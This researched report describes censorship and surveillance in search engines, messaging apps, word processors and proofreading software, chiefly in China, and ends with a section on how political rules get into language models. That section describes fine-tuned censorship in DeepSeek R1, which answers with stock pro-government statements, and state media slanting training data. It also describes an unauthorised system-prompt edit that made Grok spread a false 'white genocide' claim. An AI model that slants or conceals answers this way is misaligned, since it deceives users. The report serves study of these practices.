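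The study does not show that a Chinese official asked Microsoft to apply this filter abroad, or that anyone at Microsoft decided to. In June 2021, when Bing's image search returned nothing for "tank man" in the United States and elsewhere, Microsoft blamed "accidental human error". An accident seems the likelier explanation here too. The missing names kept changing, and Bing left out 30 sensitive names in Chinese characters for Americans who used it in English, but only 5 for those who used it in Chinese. A company trying to please Beijing would be unlikely to filter fewer names for Chinese readers, the audience Beijing cares about most. The Chinese state still bears some responsibility, because without its censorship rules Microsoft would probably not have had such a filter.

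### Apple's engraving filter

Apple engraves short messages on some of its products, and its website checks the text as the customer types. This filter can reject a message rather than just omit suggestions. The site then invites the customer to try "initials, lucky numbers, and favorite emoji", without identifying the word that caused the problem.

Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) tested 505,902 terms on Apple's engraving pages for six regions, using terms from Chinese apps' blocklists and public code projects. It found 1,105 filtering rules. In mainland China, Apple blocked 458 political keywords, including "human rights". It also blocked 174 of these in Hong Kong and 29 in Taiwan, where customers could not engrave "Chairman Mao" or "Falun Gong" although no Taiwanese law forbids it. The study found no political rules for Japan, Canada or the United States.

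The origin of these rules is clearer than in Bing's case. Every Chinese-language rule for Taiwan also applied in Hong Kong, and every one for Hong Kong also applied in mainland China. The Hong Kong and Taiwan lists look like shortened versions of a mainland list, rather than short lists that Apple later expanded, because they contained words in simplified characters that Apple would not engrave there anyway.

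Apple seems to have copied parts of the mainland list as well. It banned insults aimed at the staff of an online game, and the address of a pop singer's fan forum that had been offline since 2005. Both appear in a long sequence of terms that almost entirely matches the blocklist of a game by the Chinese company NetEase.

Apple told Citizen Lab that it curated the rules largely by hand and that no government agency or third party was involved. The BBC's *Apple censors engraving service, report claims* quotes a letter in which the company said its systems "ensure local laws and customs are respected". Apple could have copied a list already in circulation without involving anyone else, so its denial may be accurate, but it is hard to believe that anyone at Apple considered each term.

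Apple had extended a mainland Chinese restriction to Hong Kong before, in a tool closer to everyday writing. In 2019 it hid the Taiwanese flag emoji from people who had set their iPhone's region to Hong Kong or Macau. Until then, it had hidden the emoji only in mainland China.

Citizen Lab repeated the engraving test in February 2022, six months after publishing the first results. Its report *Engrave Condition* (2022) says that Apple had dropped the political rules in Taiwan but kept them in Hong Kong, including those against "freedom of the press" and "true universal suffrage". Hong Kong's National Security Law lets the police demand deletions, but it does not tell companies to filter in advance, and Citizen Lab knew of no other major American technology company that filtered in advance there. Carelessness explains the original Taiwanese rules quite well, but it no longer explains the ones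 in Hong Kong, because Apple had the same information about both places and fixed only one. Citizen Lab considers it plausible that Apple wanted to please the Chinese government, but has no evidence that the government ordered the filtering.

Knockel and Ruan doubt that any company can censor some users of a platform without eventually affecting the others. They suggest that Microsoft either end its Chinese filter or split the service in two. Taiwan is a partial counterexample, because Apple removed its political rules there while keeping them in mainland China, but it did so only after outsiders had published the rules.

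These measurements date from 2021 and 2022, so they don't show what either filter does now. *Microsoft Bing's censorship in China is even "more extreme" than Chinese companies'* (Chiu, 2024) reports on a later Citizen Lab study of Bing, but that study covered search and translation inside China. It doesn't show whether Bing now suggests "june fourth" to Americans.

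## Messaging apps that drop or report messages

A messaging app receives a text after the writer has finished it, so it can block the text or send a copy to someone else. The Chinese version of Skype did both from inside the app, while WeChat filters messages on the company's servers.

### TOM-Skype's word lists

Skype entered China through a joint venture with TOM Online, a Chinese mobile internet company, which distributed a modified version of Skype called TOM-Skype. By 2006 the program was known to filter text chats. Skype replied that its encryption was unaffected and that censored messages were "simply discarded and not displayed or transmitted anywhere".

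*Breaching Trust* (Villeneuve, 2008), a Citizen Lab report, showed that this was untrue. TOM-Skype contained an encrypted file of banned words. When a message contained one, the program hid the message and uploaded a copy to one of eight servers in China. Villeneuve could read the copies because TOM Online had left both the servers and the key to decrypt the logs open to the public. The logs for August and September 2008 held 1,045,800 messages. Many were duplicates, partly because people kept resending messages that failed to appear, but 166,766 were unique. Each entry included the full text, the sender's username, an internet address, the date and the time.

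Encryption could not prevent this because the filter ran on the user's own computer, where messages have to be readable. It could copy the text before encryption or after decryption. Even people who had never installed TOM-Skype could be reported. If they used ordinary Skype to send a banned word to a TOM-Skype user, the recipient's program reported the message and the sender's username.

Many of the logged messages were merely obscene. Villeneuve removed those containing English obscenities and machine-translated most of the rest. Of the 96,499 translated messages, 15,156 contained "communist" and 6,744 contained "Falun". These counts are rough because he searched the English translations.

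When Villeneuve pasted political words from the logs into TOM-Skype, the program neither blocked nor uploaded them. The logs also contained questions followed by apparent answers, so some logged messages must have been delivered. Other logged messages contained only "thank you" or "123". He suspected that TOM Online was recording certain users or chats whatever they wrote, but could not confirm it.

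#### Extracting the lists

In 2011, Knockel, Crandall and Saia reverse-engineered several versions of TOM-Skype for *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*. The older versions had a built-in filter list of 108 words. After starting up, the program downloaded a newer list, by then 442 words long, and used that instead. TOM Online could therefore change the filter without asking users to install an update.

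To decode the list, the researchers made the program download it from a server they controlled. They already knew that it blocked a particular English swear word, so they deleted half the entries and checked whether it still did. Repeating this finds one entry among 442 in about nine steps. They then altered the entry little by little until they had worked out the rule:

P_i = (C_i ⊕ 104) − C_{i−1} (mod 255)

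Here C_i is a number in the scrambled entry, C_{i−1} is the number before it, and P_i is the code for a letter of the original word. ⊕ means comparing two numbers in binary and writing 1 where their digits differ and 0 where they match. If an entry begins with 16 and 30, then 30 ⊕ 104 = 118, and 118 − 16 = 102, which is the standard code for "f". Later versions used much stronger encryption, but the program needed the key to read its own list, so the key was also on every user's computer.

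TOM-Skype 5.1 also had a separate list of 158 words that made it report a message without blocking it. All but seven were about the demolition of homes in Beijing. The list supports Villeneuve's suspicion that TOM-Skype logged some messages it let through, although he had tested an older version.

Some entries on the blocking lists were very specific, such as "McDonald's in front of Chunxi Road in Chengdu", a meeting point from instructions for protests in 2011. Most versions of the app would have dropped a message containing that address and reported it to TOM Online.

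Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, in *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, kept downloading the lists daily until January 2013 and did the same for Sina UC, another Chinese chat program. They collected 4,256 different keywords, but only 138 (3.2%) appeared in both programs. The small overlap suggests that, as with China's search platforms, the companies received general instructions and chose most of the words themselves.

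The lists show that the companies followed their users' tricks closely. They included "May 35th" and "32x2", both ways of writing June Fourth without the usual words. In September 2012 TOM Online added words about an island dispute with Japan but encrypted them in an outdated format, so the program could not use them. It added them again the next day with the same error.

By then TOM Online had cut the blocking lists in recent versions to a single keyword, but it kept updating the surveillance lists. The newest versions also sent TOM Online more information than before, including the recipient's name. To a user, censorship would have seemed looser, since almost every message now arrived.

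TOM-Skype ended in 2013, when Microsoft, by then Skype's owner, switched to another Chinese partner. Researchers at the University of New Mexico found no added filtering or surveillance in the new program, but pointed out that Microsoft could still filter or monitor messages on its servers.

### WeChat's filter

WeChat keeps its list of blocked words on its servers, so researchers have to guess words and send them to see whether they are blocked. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) tested 26,821 keywords taken from other Chinese apps, using two accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number. In group chats, WeChat blocked 174 of the keywords. In one-to-one chats, it blocked only two in June 2016, the simplified and traditional spellings of "Falun Gong", and none in August.

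The 174 terms are only the part of WeChat's list that overlapped with the sample, and the full list may have been much longer. They do indicate the filter's purpose, since 96 referred to the Tiananmen crackdown and only one to pornography, although the sample contained thousands of terms about sex, drugs, weapons and gambling.

The researchers saved time by pasting many keywords into one message. If WeChat blocked the message, they split it in half and tried again. They found that 79 of the 174 entries were combinations, which WeChat blocked only when all the parts appeared in the same message. One combination was "six four", "student" and "democracy movement". WeChat blocked a harmless message whose writer gave 4 June as a birthday, mentioned being a student and described reading a book about democracy movements, but it delivered each of the three terms when sent separately. Combinations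 let a company block a subject without blocking the everyday words used to discuss it, but they make it hard for a writer to work out why a message was blocked.

In 2013 WeChat told senders that a message had broken "local laws, regulations and policies". By June 2016 it dropped messages without warning either the sender or the recipient.

WeChat keeps filtering mainland accounts when they are used abroad, as it did in the 2016 keyword tests, which all ran on Canadian networks. Linking such an account to a foreign number later does not remove the filter, so a Chinese student who moves to Toronto and switches to a Canadian number is still subject to it. Citizen Lab could not tell whether Tencent intended this or whether it was a side effect of tying all its China-only features, including mobile payments, to the original registration.

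#### Evidence of state orders

AFP's *'One app, two systems'* (2016) quotes Tencent as saying that it "respects and complies to local laws and regulations". A government order very likely caused one of WeChat's blocks, though there is no published proof that Tencent received the order. At the G20 summit in Hangzhou, which began on 4 September 2016, Xi Jinping misread a line about being lenient to farmers and told his audience to "loosen clothing". State propaganda departments ordered media and technology groups to censor references to the slip, and by 6 September WeChat was blocking the phrase even in one-to-one chats.

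### How WeChat filters images and files

A simple word filter would miss banned text in a picture, so WeChat reads the text in images and compares each image with a blacklist. Both checks are too slow to run on every image before WeChat delivers it.

Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) explains how WeChat blocks images. Its server calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, for each image. If the hash is on a list of banned hashes, the server drops the image. Otherwise it delivers the image and analyses it afterwards. If the analysis finds something sensitive, WeChat adds the hash to the list and blocks the same file the next time anyone sends it, even seconds later.

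Changing the file slightly gives it a new hash, so it gets through once more. In earlier work, the researchers had sent many images only once, seen them arrive, and so underestimated the filtering in group chats. Their own tests were also adding hashes to the list.

With this corrected, they retested 128 images that WeChat had censored before. WeChat still censored 111 of them somewhere in the app, blocking 109 in group chats but only 36 in one-to-one chats. As with keywords, WeChat seems to filter more when a message could reach more people.

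#### Files sent between foreign accounts

Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) found that WeChat also analyses files shared only among accounts registered outside China. Users can't normally notice this surveillance because the files arrive as usual. The researchers detected it through the list of banned hashes.

Researchers set up one group chat with three accounts registered to Canadian numbers and another with two Canadian accounts and one mainland account. They created new documents about Falun Gong by adding random characters to the same text, which gave each document a hash that WeChat had never seen. WeChat could not block new documents immediately, and more than 100 had reached the mainland account when first sent. But in all three trials where the researchers sent a document in the all-Canadian chat first, WeChat blocked it the first time they sent it to the mainland account.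 WeChat must therefore have already analysed the document in the Canadian chat.

Images were harder to test because by then WeChat could block some new ones immediately. It blocked 49 of 60 new images sent straight to the mainland account, and all 60 that had first been sent among the Canadian accounts. The probability of a difference this large by chance is about 0.0008.

A further experiment did not need statistics. WeChat used the MD5 hash function, which has a known weakness that lets people prepare two different files with the same hash. The researchers made 20 such pairs, each with one sensitive and one harmless image. They sent the sensitive images only among the Canadian accounts, then sent the harmless ones to the mainland account. WeChat blocked all 20 harmless images. When the researchers repeated the test with new pairs without sending the sensitive images first, WeChat blocked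 none.

Recalling a file did not prevent WeChat from blocking it later either. The researchers sent ten sensitive documents between foreign accounts and recalled each one immediately. An hour later, WeChat blocked all ten when they were sent to a mainland account. This included five trials in which the original sender's account had a Belgian number, although WeChat's support pages advised users in the European Union to recall messages to remove personal information.

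Citizen Lab saw no censorship between the foreign accounts. But WeChat used the files they exchanged to help censor people in China, and the senders had no way of knowing. Tencent's privacy policies did not make this clear, and the company did not answer the researchers' questions about it. The experiments ran from November 2019 to January 2020 and covered only documents and images, so they don't show whether WeChat analysed ordinary text messages between foreign accounts.

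### Government word lists for text messages

Governments have also tried to filter SMS, which travels over mobile operators' networks rather than through an app. Two attempts in 2011 are well documented because someone leaked the filter lists.

In February 2011, shortly after uprisings removed the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, Uganda's telecoms regulator sent operators an openly political list of words to watch for during the presidential election. It included "Tunisia", "Egypt", "Mubarak", "dictator", "people power" and the local word for "rubbish". According to *Intermediary Liability in Uganda*, by Kalemera, Nalwoga and Wakabi, operators had to flag any message containing a listed word, read the rest of it, block it if they thought it might incite the public, and report blocked messages to the regulator within 48 hours. Some press reports counted 18 words and others 13 terms, probably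 because some treated an entry such as "army/police/UPDF" as one term and others as several.

The regulator confirmed that the list was genuine, but Kalemera and colleagues could not establish whether any operator complied with the order or submitted a report. According to Capital FM's *Uganda to censor text messages on voting day*, a spokesman admitted that the regulator could not screen messages itself and said it hoped the companies could. On voting day, an AFP journalist in Kampala texted a colleague "Egypt. Mubarak. Dictator. Tunisia." and the message arrived. One message doesn't prove that every operator ignored the order, and staff might have read this one and let it through.

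Pakistan's list was much longer and mainly concerned obscenity. On 14 November 2011 the telecoms regulator gave operators seven days to block 1,695 words and phrases, 1,109 in English and 586 in Urdu, according to Global Voices (2011). They included "Jesus Christ", "deposit" and "Budweiser". The digital rights group EFF reported that the regulator appeared to have taken the list from one the American National Football League used to stop customers printing rude words on shirts.

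The operators delayed and asked for clearer instructions, and users could still send listed words shortly before the deadline. On 22 November, after public ridicule and protests, the regulator backed down. AFP's *PTA shelves 'obscene' text message ban* (2011) reports that a committee including operators and civil society groups was to decide on a final list. Unlike a filter built quietly into an app, Pakistan's ban depended on private operators that could object, and its list was public enough to be mocked.

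### Russia's MAX

A government can also get its citizens to use an app that it trusts. Since September 2025, Russia has required sellers to pre-install MAX, a messenger developed by the Russian social media company VK, on every smartphone and tablet. *The Max Messenger* (2026), a study by the digital security lab InterSecLab, reports that Russia blocked Signal in August 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, and began mass blocking of Telegram in March 2026. People increasingly need MAX for government services, including enrolling a child in school.

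InterSecLab watched MAX for nine weeks. According to Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils individual* (2026), the researchers used real accounts, captured the app's traffic before encryption and checked what they saw against its code. They found that VK can change the app's settings for a single account or a group of accounts without an update or notice. The Moscow Times' *VK может удаленно включать слежку за пользователями Max* (2026) lists features VK can switch on this way, including detecting VPNs, transcribing voice messages and checking the contents of chats. MAX also lacks end-to-end encryption, which would prevent the company from reading messages as they pass through its servers.

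In September 2026 VK added a clause to MAX's privacy policy that lets it record which channels people view and how they react to posts, according to The Moscow Times' *«Передает данные ФСБ». Госмессенджер Max начал следить за лайками и комментариями россиян* (2026).

Mandatory installation and VK's ability to monitor what people write are therefore proven, but neither proves that MAX drops messages containing political words. VK can switch on a feature that checks chats, but that doesn't show whether it would use the feature to log, report or block messages. Proving that MAX filters messages would require tests like those done on WeChat, with matched political and harmless messages sent between several accounts.

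### Comparing filters on the device and on the server

What the user sees does not depend on where the filter runs. TOM-Skype and WeChat both blocked messages without explanation, but older versions of TOM-Skype also removed the message from the sender's window, which gave people a clue, and they sent it again. WeChat leaves the message on the sender's screen, which hides the blocking far better. Either company could have displayed a warning, as WeChat did in the past.

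The location matters much more to researchers. As with Green Dam, they could extract TOM-Skype's complete lists, including the words it reported without blocking. Sending test messages would not have revealed those words, because reporting them had no visible effect.

Even a very large test of WeChat misses most of the keyword combinations it could block. Citizen Lab's 26,821 keywords can form about 360 million pairs. A message with 100 keywords tests 4,950 pairs at once, so covering them all would take at least 73,000 messages. Covering every set of four would take more than five billion, and WeChat sometimes bans accounts used for such tests. In August 2016, WeChat was blocking a four-part combination about a protest against a possible nuclear plant in the city of Lianyungang. The researchers found it because they were following the news, and by November WeChat had stopped blocking it.

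Both kinds of list can change quickly. One TOM-Skype surveillance list grew to 1,421 words in May 2011 and shrank to 399 the next day. A change on a server can reach everyone at once, whereas different versions of TOM-Skype kept using different lists. But deciding what to ban seems to be the slowest step. Crandall and colleagues found that the companies added words about some events within a day and about others only after weeks or months. A major crisis can lead to many additions. The South China Morning Post reports that in early 2020 Citizen Lab found more than 500 blocked keyword combinations about the coronavirus on WeChat.

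End-to-end encryption protects against a filter on the server, because the company can't read the messages, but not against a filter in the app, as TOM-Skype showed. A government that controls the app could allow strong encryption and still filter every message.

Developers can make an app hard to inspect even when it runs on the user's own phone. MAX, for example, shuts down when it detects analysis tools and uses its own communication protocol instead of standard web encryption. InterSecLab got past these obstacles, but VK can set features separately for each account, so the absence of a filter on a test phone is weak evidence that other users' phones have none.

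## Word processors and proofreading software

A text may stay in a word processor for months before anyone else reads it. In 2022 a dispute over WPS, Kingsoft's office suite, cast doubt on many writers' assumption that a company cannot access a draft on their own computer.

### The locked novel

The novelist whom WPS locked out of her draft uses the pseudonym Mitu. According to Feng, in *Chinese word processor WPS accused of censorship*, she could not open the file from WPS's cloud storage or in the WPS program on her computer, but she could still open it in Microsoft Word and Tencent Docs. So the text was intact, and WPS was blocking access to it.

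Mitu said the draft was completely clean and stressed that she had not published or sold it. She said WPS apologised after she reported the problem, told her that the file was fine and restored access within two days. According to Global Voices, she also said WPS admitted to a flaw in its detection system. If so, the lock was a false alarm, but the only public evidence of these admissions is her account of a private exchange.

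Mitu had complained about her file, but Kingsoft's public statements were about a link. *Office Suite Provider Kingsoft Denies Deleting User Data* (Shi, 2022) reports that on 13 July the company said it had blocked a link that someone had allegedly used to share illegal documents. Kingsoft also said that it never censors, locks or deletes files on users' own computers, but that the law obliges it to review everything distributed through its platform.

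Both accounts could be roughly true. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *China Just Censored an Entire Novel While it Was Being Written*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Mitu had saved the draft online and shared it with an editor in 2021. She also said that she could not open the newer version of her file after WPS synchronised it with an older one in the cloud. If Kingsoft blocked the shared copy and WPS treated the copy on her computer as the same document, WPS would open neither copy, while Word, which doesn't check with Kingsoft's servers, would still open the file. This explanation fits the published facts, but nobody has confirmed it.

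As a test, a Beijing News reporter shared a WPS document with sensitive content, and the link then led to a notice denying access. The reporter explained that pressing "share" uploads the document to the server and triggers a review, but could not explain why Mitu's local copy was affected. The published result covers only a shared document, so it remains unclear whether WPS also reviewed cloud files that users had not shared. A better test would put the same passage in three documents: one kept only on the computer, one synchronised but never shared, and one shared.

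It is also unknown which passage caused the lock or whether it was political, since WPS filters pornography too. Other users complained that a term paper and a class presentation outline had disappeared, but no one seems to have verified these complaints.

Mitu could still open the file in other programs without help from Kingsoft or a court, but a writer whose only copy is in a company's cloud doesn't have that safeguard.

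### The 2023 language provisions

Kingsoft cited general laws on online content in its defence. Since 1 March 2023, Chinese writing tools have also had to follow the *信息技术产品国家通用语言文字使用管理规定* ("Provisions on the Use of the National Common Language in Information Technology Products"). The national common language is Mandarin, written in standard characters. China's Ministry of Education, which oversees language policy, announced the rules that January, according to Sixth Tone's *China Promotes Language Standardization in IT Products, Publications* (2023).

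Article 2 covers nearly every tool that a writer in China might use. It lists input systems, operating systems and office suites as "basic software", and puts machine translation, intelligent writing and intelligent proofreading in a separate group of language-processing software. Digital publications are covered too. These are the articles that matter most for writing tools:

| Article | What it requires | Penalty in the provisions |
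|---|---|---|
| 3 | All covered products should support national sovereignty and dignity, promote core socialist values and follow language standards | None |
| 5 | Basic software must follow standards for encoding characters, fonts must show them in the standard shapes, and input systems must follow pinyin and other standards and offer some prompts about correct usage | A deadline to correct the fault, then action under laws on standards and product quality |
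| 6 | Digital publications must follow standards for characters, word forms and punctuation | A deadline to correct the fault, then action under publishing regulations |
| 7 | Language-processing software must follow language standards and keep improving its output | None |
| 8 | Office suites and proofreading software should, as needed, point out traditional or variant characters in standard text, wrong characters or symbols, non-recommended word forms and anything else that may affect standard usage | None |
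| 9 | Online platforms with functions such as intelligent writing must let users report non-standard language and must act on the reports | None |

Officials could therefore use the provisions against a font with incorrectly drawn characters, but they set no penalty for an office suite that does not reflect core socialist values or a proofreading program that fails to flag a politically unwelcome phrase. An official might stretch the catch-all at the end of Article 8 to cover political wording, but the items before it are all linguistic, and breaking Article 8 carries no penalty. Article 11 lets officials authorise outside bodies to test products, but only against language standards.

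There seems to be no public report of officials penalising a company under the provisions, for either a political or a linguistic fault. This is weak evidence that the provisions go unenforced, since a private request for a correction would probably never make the news. Still, Article 3 appears to have little force of its own. It may give officials something to cite when they pressure a company, but they already have stronger tools, including the Cybersecurity Law that Kingsoft cited and, for AI assistants, the CAC's separate rules on generative AI.

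The national language law behind the provisions became stricter on 1 January 2026, when the NPC Standing Committee's revision, *中华人民共和国国家通用语言文字法（2025 修订版）* (2025), took effect. Under the revised law, government departments, including the internet regulator, can order the maker of a non-standard product to correct it. If the maker refuses, they can issue a warning or a public criticism and discipline the managers responsible.

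*Law on the Standard Spoken and Written Chinese Language (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) presents the old law, the draft and the final text side by side. The old law required software to follow language standards but set no official penalty for violations. The September 2025 draft would have allowed further punishment in serious cases. Legislators dropped this provision from the final version, which instead defers to any other law with its own penalties.

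The revised law has the same gap as the 2023 provisions. Its political duties, including support for national unity and core socialist values, are in Article 5 of the first chapter, but the new penalties apply only to breaches of the second chapter, which contains the rules on standard usage.

### Software that flags political errors

Some commercial products go much further than these rules require. Chinese editors recognise "political errors" as a type of mistake, alongside typos and wrong dates. Jiang (2009), in *我国大陆学术期刊英文地址栏*, found that the English address lines in mainland academic journals often implied that Taiwan was a separate country. Jiang called such errors very severe and urged editors, publishers and officials to eliminate them.

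Percent, a Chinese software company, sells a proofreading system that plugs into Word and WPS. According to its product page, the system checks politicians' names and job titles, whether they match, and whether officials are listed in order of rank. It also checks political slogans and wording about Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and compares the politicians in a picture with those named in the text. On the page, Percent claims an average accuracy above 95% for political information and above 90% for basic words, but doesn't say whether these figures count missed errors, false alarms or both, so it is hard to judge from them how well the system works.

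*无忧智慧公文产品白皮书*, from CTyun, the cloud business of state-owned China Telecom, describes a similar product for official documents. The product sorts mistakes into 25 types in three groups, which cover political affairs, factual knowledge and basic language. The political group includes errors about leaders, departures from fixed official expressions and misquotations of important speeches, including Xi Jinping's. One setting concentrates on political errors and is less strict about ordinary typos.

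Not all Chinese proofreading tools include political checks. Alibaba Cloud offers a general correction service that returns only spelling errors. In an example from its documentation, the service corrects one wrong character in the word for "banana". A general correction service from CTyun corrects only wrong characters that sound or look like the right ones.

A few years ago, general chatbots were a poor substitute for specialised proofreading software. Chen and Ye (2024), in *Evaluation and suggestions on the application effects of artificial intelligence tools*, tested six of them, including ChatGPT and Alibaba's Qwen, on sentences and paragraphs with deliberate mistakes. The chatbots helped with language and logic but could not detect the political errors. This may partly explain the market for specialised products, though current models would probably do much better.

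#### A flagged phrase

Neither vendor publishes its full list of rules, but Percent says it uses text from Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, to recognise politicians. Xinhua's *新华社新闻信息报道中的禁用词和慎用词* (2019), a list of banned and restricted words for its reporters, is a reasonable guide to what such software would look for.

Suppose a clerk writes, "The Taiwan government said that its Ministry of Culture would fund ten films." Xinhua bans "Taiwan government" and prefers "Taiwan authorities" or "the Taiwan side", because the Chinese government does not recognise a separate state there. A program that follows Xinhua's list and works as CTyun describes would highlight "Taiwan government", label it a political error, give the reason and suggest "Taiwan authorities".

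"Ministry of Culture" is harder to correct automatically. Xinhua's replacement is "the department in charge of cultural affairs in Taiwan", but a simple search for "Ministry of Culture" would also flag France's. The program has to tell from context whose ministry is meant, and a language model helps with this. "Taipei city government" needs no correction, since Xinhua lets reporters use "government" for most provincial and local bodies in Taiwan.

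If the clerk accepts both suggestions, the sentence becomes "The Taiwan authorities said that the department in charge of cultural affairs in Taiwan would fund ten films." It gives the same facts about the films but no longer implies that Taiwan has a national government.

The clerk can also ignore a suggestion or add the phrase to a list of permitted terms. A flag is therefore milder than the substitution on a North Korean phone and far more open than Apple's hidden list. But CTyun describes ways for an organisation to make it stronger. Staff can add their own banned and sensitive words, and if a user sets a different replacement for a flagged phrase, the program makes that change automatically the next time. The product can generate an error report for other departments, and a clerk may not want to leave a political error in it.

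The same product can also write the first draft, using DeepSeek's model. The user enters a topic, an outline or keywords, and the model produces one of 15 kinds of formal government document or a more routine text, such as a speech or a work summary. If the draft already uses the official wording, the proofreading software flags nothing, and the clerk never sees that other wording was possible.

#### Who has to use it

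Neither the 2023 provisions nor the revised language law requires anyone to use political proofreading software. Vendors market it to government offices, and Percent also lists publishers, newsrooms, schools and businesses as customers. Some of these employers may well make their staff use it, but there seem to be no public figures on how many do.

Who uses the software matters a lot. A government office that checks its own announcements for official wording is controlling its own speech, much as a newspaper does when it enforces a house style. When a publisher runs the same program on a novelist's manuscript, it applies the official wording to the work of someone who doesn't speak for the state. A publisher that expects trouble over a political error has a good reason to do this, so the software can spread without any order to use it.

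### The case for language standards

Most of the requirements in the 2023 provisions are useful to writers whatever their politics. If two programs encode characters differently, a name typed in one may appear as a blank box in the other. The provisions also require accessible language features in products for disabled and elderly people, and call for children's products to suit how children learn to read and write. China Daily reports that over 80% of the population can speak Mandarin. The large minority who can't may find consistent spelling and pronunciation in their software particularly helpful.

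The government also has openly political reasons for promoting Mandarin. NPC Observer's *China Amends Common Language Law to Expand Mandarin Use* explains that Xi Jinping regards a common language as the key to making all ethnic groups identify with the nation and the Communist Party. Tibetan Review, an exile publication, expects the growing use of Mandarin in minority areas to come at the expense of people's mother tongues. The 2023 provisions apply only to the processing of Chinese, so they don't directly restrict Tibetan or Uyghur software. But the state can also favour political goals through the language technology it supports, without penalising anyone. An official guide to language-technology projects, *国家关键领域语言科技赋能选项指南* (2025), backs work on teaching and scientific terminology, and on the "value alignment" of AI output.

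Even a purely linguistic correction can have a political effect. Chinese writers often get past filters by replacing a sensitive character with one that sounds the same, and a program that flags wrong characters will suggest changing it back. Most such evasion may be commercial, though. Sixth Tone cites a Zhejiang University report in which 67% of the "illegal terms" on online platforms came from businesses and traders trying to avoid censorship.

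Xinhua's list mixes useful corrections with political ones. Xinhua uses it to tell reporters to avoid slurs for disabled people and not to call suspects criminals before a court has convicted them. But 58 of its 102 entries are about Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and territorial claims, and one of these replaces "Umbrella Movement", the usual name for Hong Kong's 2014 democracy protests, with "illegal Occupy Central". A proofreading program that adopted the whole list would present all the terms it rules out as errors.

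Proofreading software can separate political checks from language checks. CTyun's product checks for every type of error by default, but users can turn off the political checks and keep the rest. Language standards would also bring the same practical benefits in encoding, accessibility and spell checking without Article 3's duty to promote core socialist values.

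## How political rules are built into a language model

Proofreading software checks a text against lists of phrases, which its vendor could print out. A language model can follow a political rule without one. The rule may be somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, or in a single sentence in the software around the model.

To build an AI writing assistant, a developer trains a model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of requests with good answers. When someone uses the product, the provider puts a system prompt, a set of instructions that users usually can't see, in front of their text. The software then turns the model's scores for possible next words into probabilities. Separate programs called classifiers may check the user's request or the finished answer.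 A political rule can enter at any of these five points:

| Where the rule enters | Cost | Time to change it | What users can see | In a copy that others download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | High, if it means training a new model | Months | Almost nothing | Remains, and is hard to remove |
| Fine-tuning | Low to moderate | Hours to weeks | Refusals and stock phrases, but rarely slanted wording | Remains until someone retrains the model |
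| System prompt | Almost none | Minutes | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it | Absent |
| Word probabilities | Almost none for one word, more for a whole subject | Minutes | Nothing | Absent, unless the developer builds the change into the weights |
| Classifiers | Moderate to build, low to adjust | Minutes to days | Often an error message or a missing answer | Usually absent |

The costs and times are rough estimates, and they depend on the size of the model and the breadth of the rule.

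### Training data

A developer can keep an idea out of a model by deleting documents about it before training, or promote it by adding more. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered their training data to reduce Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian web text on those subjects mostly repeats the official position. The developers chose to do this themselves, but a government could order the same kind of filtering to protect its official position.

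A government can also affect models built by companies it has no power over, because it influences what is on the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this for China. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, then searched for long passages from them in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models.

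More than 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and random Chinese web pages had smaller effects. When asked whether China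 is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

Articles added in extra training at the end probably affect a model more than the same articles mixed into the original data. The experiment therefore shows that state media can slant a model, but not how much they slant commercial ones.

The effect could be larger in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

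### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and a few examples can be enough. For the paper *R1dacted*, researchers fine-tuned a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its maths and science test results barely suffered, and the training needed only four graphics processors.

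Ten examples produced a rate of 82%, or 98.5% when they all ended in the same refusal. The censorship also spread to political subjects the added examples had not covered. A developer can therefore install a rule like this easily but may struggle to confine it to one subject.

Censorship is built into the weights of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download. The same researchers collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and three other models rated as harmless. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock statements praising China or its government's position. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 censored about 13% of the same questions, and six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output each censored at most 0.3%. Selecting questions that R1 censored exaggerates the contrast, but it can hardly explain a gap this large.

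A rule trained into a model's weights remains in every downloaded copy, but others can remove it with further training. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and its version showed none of these forms of censorship on the 10,030 questions. Many companies that build on an open-weight model will not retrain it and may pass on the model's rules without knowing it.

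### The system prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so changing it doesn't require retraining the model. Because the model calculates its probabilities from all the text it is given, including the system prompt, adding one sentence to the prompt can influence every conversation.

A single edit to a chatbot's system prompt can affect its answers even to unrelated questions. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, this false information appeared for several hours in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which it said "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted by IT-Online).

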